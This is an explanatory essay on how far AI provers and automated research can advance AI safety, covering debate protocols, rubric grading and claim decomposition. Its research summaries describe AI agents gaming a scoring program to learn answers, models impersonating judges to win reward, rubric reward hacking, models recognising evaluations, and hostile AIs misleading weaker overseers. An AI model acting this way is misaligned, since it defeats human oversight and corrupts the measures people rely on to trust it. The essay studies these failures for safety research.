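An AI that invents its own questions has no such list. Suppose it produces 10,000 correct theorems, of which 1% are important, and mathematicians have time to study 200. If they choose at random, they will find about two important ones. If the AI produces 20,000 theorems of the same quality, they will still find about two. If they could choose well enough that 5% of the theorems they studied were important, they would find about ten. Once there are more correct theorems than mathematicians can study, further progress depends on judging which ones are important, which the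 checker can't do.

Trying many directions works best when a program can score the value of each result, such as the speed of a piece of code. In data analysis, trying many directions can make matters worse because it gives an adviser more certified results to pick from, as with the red cards. In the debt study, with the arithmetic corrected, the choices about missing years and weighting give four averages: 0.3%, 1.9%, 1.9% and 2.2%. An adviser who wanted to argue for spending cuts could report the 0.3%.

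## Would unlimited theorem proving speed up AI safety research?

In the oracle dialogue, Bob estimates that if the AI safety institute MIRI had owned a perfect theorem prover throughout its history, its work would be only a week or a month further along. AI provers are now good enough for people to test that estimate.

### A week or a month

Bob recalls that MIRI's researchers rarely knew exactly which theorem they wanted without also knowing whether it was true, and that when this did happen, it never lasted more than about a week. If unlimited theorem proving would have saved them one month in ten years of research, then proving took less than 1% of their time. Whoever wrote Bob's lines evidently had inside knowledge of MIRI, so the estimate deserves some weight. But the dialogue doesn't record which questions MIRI asked or how long each stayed open.

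The estimate also assumes that researchers with a prover would have asked the same questions as they did without one. People who expect to spend three weeks on a proof will write down few exact conjectures. If an answer took an hour, they could write down ten candidate definitions, check whether each has an absurd consequence, and drop the ones that do. The prover would then shorten the search for the right theorem too, which Bob thought it couldn't help with.

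A laboratory could test this by keeping a dated list of every exact statement its researchers want to settle. It could give a random half of the list to a prover immediately, hold back the other half for six months, and then compare progress on the work that depends on each half. Counting the settled statements would not be enough, because a prover can settle hundreds that nobody uses. No laboratory appears to have run such a trial, but a few groups pose exact questions, and one group recently got an answer from AI.

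### Kosoy's question

Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of agents called the learning-theoretic agenda, which MIRI has helped fund. Kosoy says in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the theory should eventually let people prove, under clear assumptions, that a method of aligning AI works. One of the theory's main aims is to explain how learning systems exploit the fact that patterns in the world are built out of simpler patterns.

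Kosoy has started with a much simpler problem, predicting the next letter of a sequence. In principle, a method called Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a program can produce, but no computer can run it. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, looks for narrower families of patterns that a fast program can provably learn with few mistakes. Two ways of describing a long word are important here:

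- A *zipline program* builds the word by interleaving shorter pieces, taking one letter from each in turn. Interleaving "ace" and "bdf" gives "abcdef".
- An *arithmetic repetition system* states some letters outright and copies the rest from earlier, evenly spaced positions. For "abababab", it can state the first two letters and add one rule, that every later letter equals the one two places before it. Its size is therefore three.

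Kosoy found a fast predictor that makes few mistakes on words with a short copying description. She also proved that, for a word of *n* letters, the shortest copying description is at most about *n*^(1/3) times as large as the shortest interleaving description. In July 2026 she asked whether this factor could be lowered.

By November her colleague Matthias Mayer had answered the question by proving that the best possible exponent is 1/4 (Mayer, 2026, *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*). For a word of a million letters, Kosoy's bound allows a factor of about 254, and Mayer's allows about 63. Because Mayer also proves that some words come close to the new bound, comparing the two kinds of description can't give Kosoy's predictor the strong guarantee she wanted for interleaved words. It is still open whether some other fast predictor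 has that guarantee, and a prover could work on that question directly.

AI systems did most of the work. OpenAI's Codex found the first upper bound of order *n*^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and Anthropic's Claude found the first lower bound that approached it. AI agents also drafted the paper and formalized nearly all of it in Lean. Mayer chose the directions, asked for a better exponent and simpler proofs, and checked that the main Lean statements matched the text.

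This is good evidence that safety researchers sometimes have an exact question waiting for an answer. Kosoy's question stayed open for months, and the answer ruled out one route to her goal. But it is a single question, and a theorem about interleaved letters is many steps from a proof that an AI is safe.

People also had to decide that these descriptions were worth studying. Kosoy presents them as possible practical substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Her first measure depended on writing each letter's position in a particular base, such as 2 or 10. She moved on because there is usually no good reason to prefer one base, which made the measure seem "rather contrived". A prover could have kept proving correct theorems about the base-2 version indefinitely.

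### A conjecture that may have no proof

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment, is looking for explanations of how neural networks behave. People don't have to understand the explanations, as long as software can use them to predict when a network will fail. This plan depends on the idea that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The center's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* states that idea as a formal conjecture.

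The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which transform a string of bits without losing information. Suppose a circuit takes 30 bits and returns 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles them thoroughly, each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should do so. If none does, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless the circuit has some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

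According to the conjecture, a fast program, called a verifier, can recognize such structure from a short hint. Every circuit with the surprising property has some hint that makes the verifier accept, while 99% of random circuits have none.

Even an unlimited prover might be unable to settle the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center thinks that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. A refutation would also imply that P ≠ NP, which is still unproven. A prover could still help with a smaller problem, by trying to prove that a particular proposed verifier accepts too many random circuits.

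People would still have to judge whether the formal conjecture captures what they mean by an explanation. A verifier could satisfy an earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, by running the circuit on a few random inputs without explaining anything, so the researchers changed the statement. They say they would change it again if somebody found a similar trick for the current version. An AI that found one would prove the conjecture, and it would also show that the conjecture doesn't capture what the researchers meant, which would be well worth knowing.

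*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* is an example of the formal work this allows. Its main result is that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. No AI system appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture itself.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes newer work that aims to estimate a network's average output from its weights, at least as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs. The researchers have managed this for one simple kind of network with random weights, and they think others could extend the work to new kinds in parallel. The center has also opened a public contest to improve its estimates. These are good tasks for an AI because people can compare an estimate with the true value.

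The estimates must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a model gives 100 safe answers in tests, a mechanistic estimate can't treat this as evidence that its other answers are safe, since the model may behave well only when tested. The Alignment Research Center has no clear definition of "mechanistic". It also has no exact conjecture for another of its aims, detecting when a model's answer looks good for the wrong reasons. Bob's objection still applies to this part of the work.

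Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the group, seems to expect the same split. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that AI can increasingly automate the group's technical work and that he is hiring someone to speed this up. But he warns that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" that only looks good in the short term. He gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

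### Bounds on what a system will do

A third kind of theorem puts an upper bound on how often a system can fail. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it runs. Given a particular controller and a mathematical model of its surroundings, this is an exact statement that a prover could try to prove.

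Engineers can make safety proofs easier by pairing an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. They then only have to prove that, over the next couple of steps, the advanced controller will leave the system in a state from which the cautious one can recover, not that everything the advanced controller does is safe. People must still decide which states count as safe and whether the model of the system covers everything that could happen.

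For a general-purpose AI, "safe" is much harder to define. The Alignment Research Center says its plan needs a mathematical function that scores an AI's outputs, or their effects on the world, by how good they are, but it has recently spent very little time looking for one. AI provers have verified a lot of ordinary software, but there seem to be few, if any, published cases of one proving a useful bound on a large language model's behaviour.

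### Is alignment research easier to check than to do?

Most alignment research doesn't consist of theorems, so how much AI can help with it depends largely on how well people can check it by other means. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. If so, people could leave the research to AI and only evaluate the results. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that checking seems easier because people think of puzzles whose solutions happen to be easy to check, but that it isn't easier in general. For example, it's easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

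In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides the work in a way that is compatible with both views. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both. He calls the rest *conceptual* research, and hopes that a huge amount of the first kind will help people automate it safely. In a discussion of the essay, he says that human evaluation has a better record in sciences such as biology and physics than in philosophy or futurism.

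This is a better guide than a general rule about checking, but many projects contain both kinds of work. For example, an experiment may show that a training method makes a model more honest on a test, but people still have to decide whether the test measures honesty.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are particularly worried about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. They argue that AIs doing safety research could, without intending sabotage, still produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new AI is safe. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so, they point out, people must rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how relevant the results are. Ten experiments that use the same honesty test are hardly better evidence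 than one if the AI has learned to recognize the test.

### Research with a score

The clearest successes of automated alignment research come from tasks with a numerical score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

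The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, so it scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

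The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions to a program that returned only a score, so some of them changed a single prediction and watched whether the score rose to learn the correct answer. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge from the weak model's labels.

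The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents hadn't used to develop it. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried a third method with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they set it up badly.

The project, which Leike co-authored, offers some support for his view. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. But they could understand these ideas, and results on the problem could be scored. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

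People also started some agents in different, loosely described directions. These agents improved faster and ended with better scores than agents given no direction, most of which soon converged on a few similar approaches. Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether research like this needs taste or just diversity.

*Automated alignment researchers* (August 2026) extends the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception. Each method's score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closes, so a method that cuts deception from 30% of tests to 12% scores 60%. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit with longer conversations.

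This is stronger evidence than a single benchmark, because a method that only exploited the original test would probably have failed the audit. But it still can't rule out a model that behaves well whenever it notices it is being tested. Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* that current AI systems know when people are evaluating them.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing tests on which agents can improve their scores without gaming them. Test design itself has no such score, and in METR's trial, staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

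## What can stand in for proof where there is no specification?

People who can't write a specification for a research plan or a policy can still check it in ways that are weaker than a proof. They can have two AI systems argue about it in front of a judge, grade it against a list of criteria, split it into smaller claims and check each one, or consult AI reviewers and records of past forecasts.

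### Two AIs and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

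Suppose an AI states how many primes there are below a trillion and must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. An opponent picks that half, and the AI has to split it again. After about 40 rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to find the flaws, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with short, easily checked proofs. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes on the last, simple question.

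Real AIs have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use quick tests to learn that a factor exists, but neither can find it. The liar divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the opponent doesn't know which. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the computing an honest debater needs, but it requires the debaters to write out their whole argument in a form people could judge.

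Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate instead. One AI, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but the other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and labels the estimator's probability too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The prover gains the size of the error if it is right about the direction and loses that amount if it is wrong.

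In the example, the estimator can report that exactly one range contains a factor and assign each range a 90% chance of containing none. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and challenges the 90% as too low, and somebody checks the range. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it averages zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9). It could average a gain only if it had located the factor.

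Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep any dishonest prover from winning without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the parts change the conclusion only slightly. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A conclusion that depends on 100 steps all being right is much less stable, because in the worst case the 1% risks add up to certain failure. Debate of this kind therefore suits accumulated evidence better than long chains of deduction, which a proof checker handles well.

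The guarantee can require a lot of computing. If stability is the same as in the drug example and there are three levels of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4⁴, or 1/256. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's gains well below that, and the bound on its computing grows with the square of the precision it needs. For answers that are right at least 90% of the time, the bound includes a factor of about 164 million, although the actual amount of computing may be far lower.

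Three of the researchers later found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early version of the paper. A proof checker could have caught that error. But the theorem assumes that people answer the final small questions correctly, and only experiments can test that.

### Do judges find the truth?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the technology. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. The researchers also tried weaker AI models as judges.

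| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people, but a single persuasive adviser did not. Even with debate, individual judges did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing, on questions that had known answers. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, since people were right 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't help. Among the AI judges in the table, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma got much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but chance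 could explain its drop.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its tests, one AI solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, another criticized the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. Criticism helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is easy to test for before relying on a judge. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

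Debate may be more useful for training an AI than for checking finished work. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

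This is the best evidence so far that debate can withstand an AI that is learning to exploit its judge. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training. The limits also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly, which would be a serious drawback in a debate about a research plan.

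### Marking against a list

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points. A rubric for a research plan might give three points for naming the main risks, two each for discussing earlier work, stating a budget and describing a fallback, and one for having no serious errors. An AI grader decides which criteria the plan meets and adds up the points. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a careful version, in which senior experts write the standards, other experts apply them to a sample of answers, and developers use the results to calibrate the AI grader. If the experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrites it.

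A high score shows that the work is good only if the grader applies the criteria correctly and the criteria cover everything that matters. There is good evidence that graders can apply criteria correctly. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators separately judged 3,695 report-criterion pairs and reached a kappa of 0.84. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an AI grader and human annotators reached 0.76 on mathematical reasoning. *LexRubric* (2026) reports that an AI grader agreed with experts on 79% of criteria for legal work, with a kappa of 0.59.

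These figures are much higher than the near-zero agreement among reviewers of National Institutes of Health grant applications, probably because rubric items are easier to judge. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a plan is promising can easily agree that it states a budget. Agreement falls again as the criteria become more subjective. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that an AI grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but both kinds of agreement were lower on open-ended tasks.

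Clearer grading criteria can make graders agree more without improving their judgments. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an AI rewrite the criteria on which five AI graders disagreed most. On news summaries, the graders' agreement with each other rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale similar to kappa, while their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other sets of tasks, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

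The assumption that the criteria cover everything fails more badly when an AI trains on the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical questions, with rubric scores as its reward. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the answers had become 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 less accurate and 2.91 less concise.

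The trained model had learned to include whatever the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and fewer than 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. The research-plan rubric above has the same weakness. A plan with a fatal flaw can score nine out of ten, because nobody can list every way a plan could fail, though it is easy to list what a good one should include.

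The result depends on AI judges' opinions of quality, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version of the model only once. When they used a better grader during training, the loss of overall quality fell from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Other researchers work on the rubrics themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in them and repairs these before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria in each training step so that the AI can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *Rubric Dropout* measures gaming by comparing the training grader's scores with those of a stronger AI. This comparison would not be possible for an AI more capable than any trusted grader, because nobody would have a stronger grader to use.

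### Splitting a claim into parts

Dividing a hard question into parts that people can manage is an old idea in AI safety. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version from 2018 called factored cognition, in which a person breaks a task into pieces that each take a reasonable time to solve. Analytica, Cheng and colleagues' forecasting system, automates the whole process. One AI agent divides the claim, others score the parts, and a last one combines the scores in a weighted sum.

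The table shows how often different versions chose the best option on the economic and financial questions. Random choice was right 48.1% of the time.

| How agents gather evidence | Accuracy without splitting | Accuracy with splitting | Cost with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic web search | 53.9% | 65.6% | $0.26 |
| Data analysis in a notebook | 62.0% | 70.1% | $1.36 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 63.0% | 71.1% | $14.10 |

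Splitting helped every time, and the gain didn't come only from spending more. A rival method that used basic search and cost about twice as much as Analytica reached only 60.7%. But the weighted sum contributed only a small part of the improvement. When the last agent instead read the sub-claim reports and gave its own overall score, the Deep Research version still reached 69.2%. Most of the benefit apparently came from examining more specific questions.

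Cheng and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect splitting to work. If the scores of ten equally weighted sub-claims each have an independent random error of about 0.2, the error in their average is only about 0.06 (0.2/√10). This assumes that the sub-claims and weights are the right ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen weights cause errors and that nobody can ensure the sub-claims are independent, but a missing sub-claim may be harder to notice. Suppose the system's sub-claims for buying Nvidia shares are that demand for AI chips will grow, competitors won't catch up and profit margins will hold. All three could be true and the shares could still fall, because their price already reflected that growth.

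Analytica lets users add a missing sub-claim and recalculate the answer, but they have to think of it first, which takes much the same knowledge as answering the original question.

### A more capable AI with bad aims

These methods are most needed when the AI that produces the work is more capable than its judge and is trying to mislead it. Supporters of debate think the guarantee can still hold in this case, and that the AI's aims matter little, because an equally capable opponent is rewarded for exposing any lie. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers every strategy a dishonest prover could use. Kenton and colleagues also instructed their model to give wrong answers. Training rewarded it for winning debates, so it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same accuracy as before.

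Doubters reply that the theorem proves only that a good estimator exists, and that training might not produce one. Kenton and colleagues call their test "relatively mild", because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than an aim the model has learned. The same model also played both sides, so if it had a hostile aim of its own, the critic might lose the debate on purpose to let a harmful plan through. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters could reveal information that people didn't want disclosed.

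The two sides also disagree about the judge. Irving and colleagues argue that once human judges are good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They suggest training judges or using majority votes if people fall below that threshold. The voting results support that suggestion. But Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games in which supervisors succeeded less often as the AI they oversaw grew stronger, though debate held up better than the other three. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

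The doubters have the stronger case about research plans and strategic advice. A debate about primes ends with a number that the judge can test, but a debate about whether a research programme will be fruitful may end with a smaller matter of judgement on which experts disagree, such as whether a certain definition is natural. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in such subjects than in mathematics.

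Rubrics offer less protection, because a hostile AI needs only one serious flaw that the rubric doesn't mention. An AI that knows the subject better than the people who wrote the rubric could choose a flaw they had never thought of. The gains from better graders and repaired criteria came from models that were only trying to get a high score, not from hostile ones.

Splitting a claim into parts protects people from a hostile AI only if somebody they trust chooses the sub-claims and weights and checks the evidence. They could then use the AI to gather evidence for each part, and perhaps have a second AI challenge that evidence. If the hostile AI does the scoring, averaging reduces random errors but not deliberate bias. An AI that raises every score by 0.2 raises the average by 0.2, however many scores there are.
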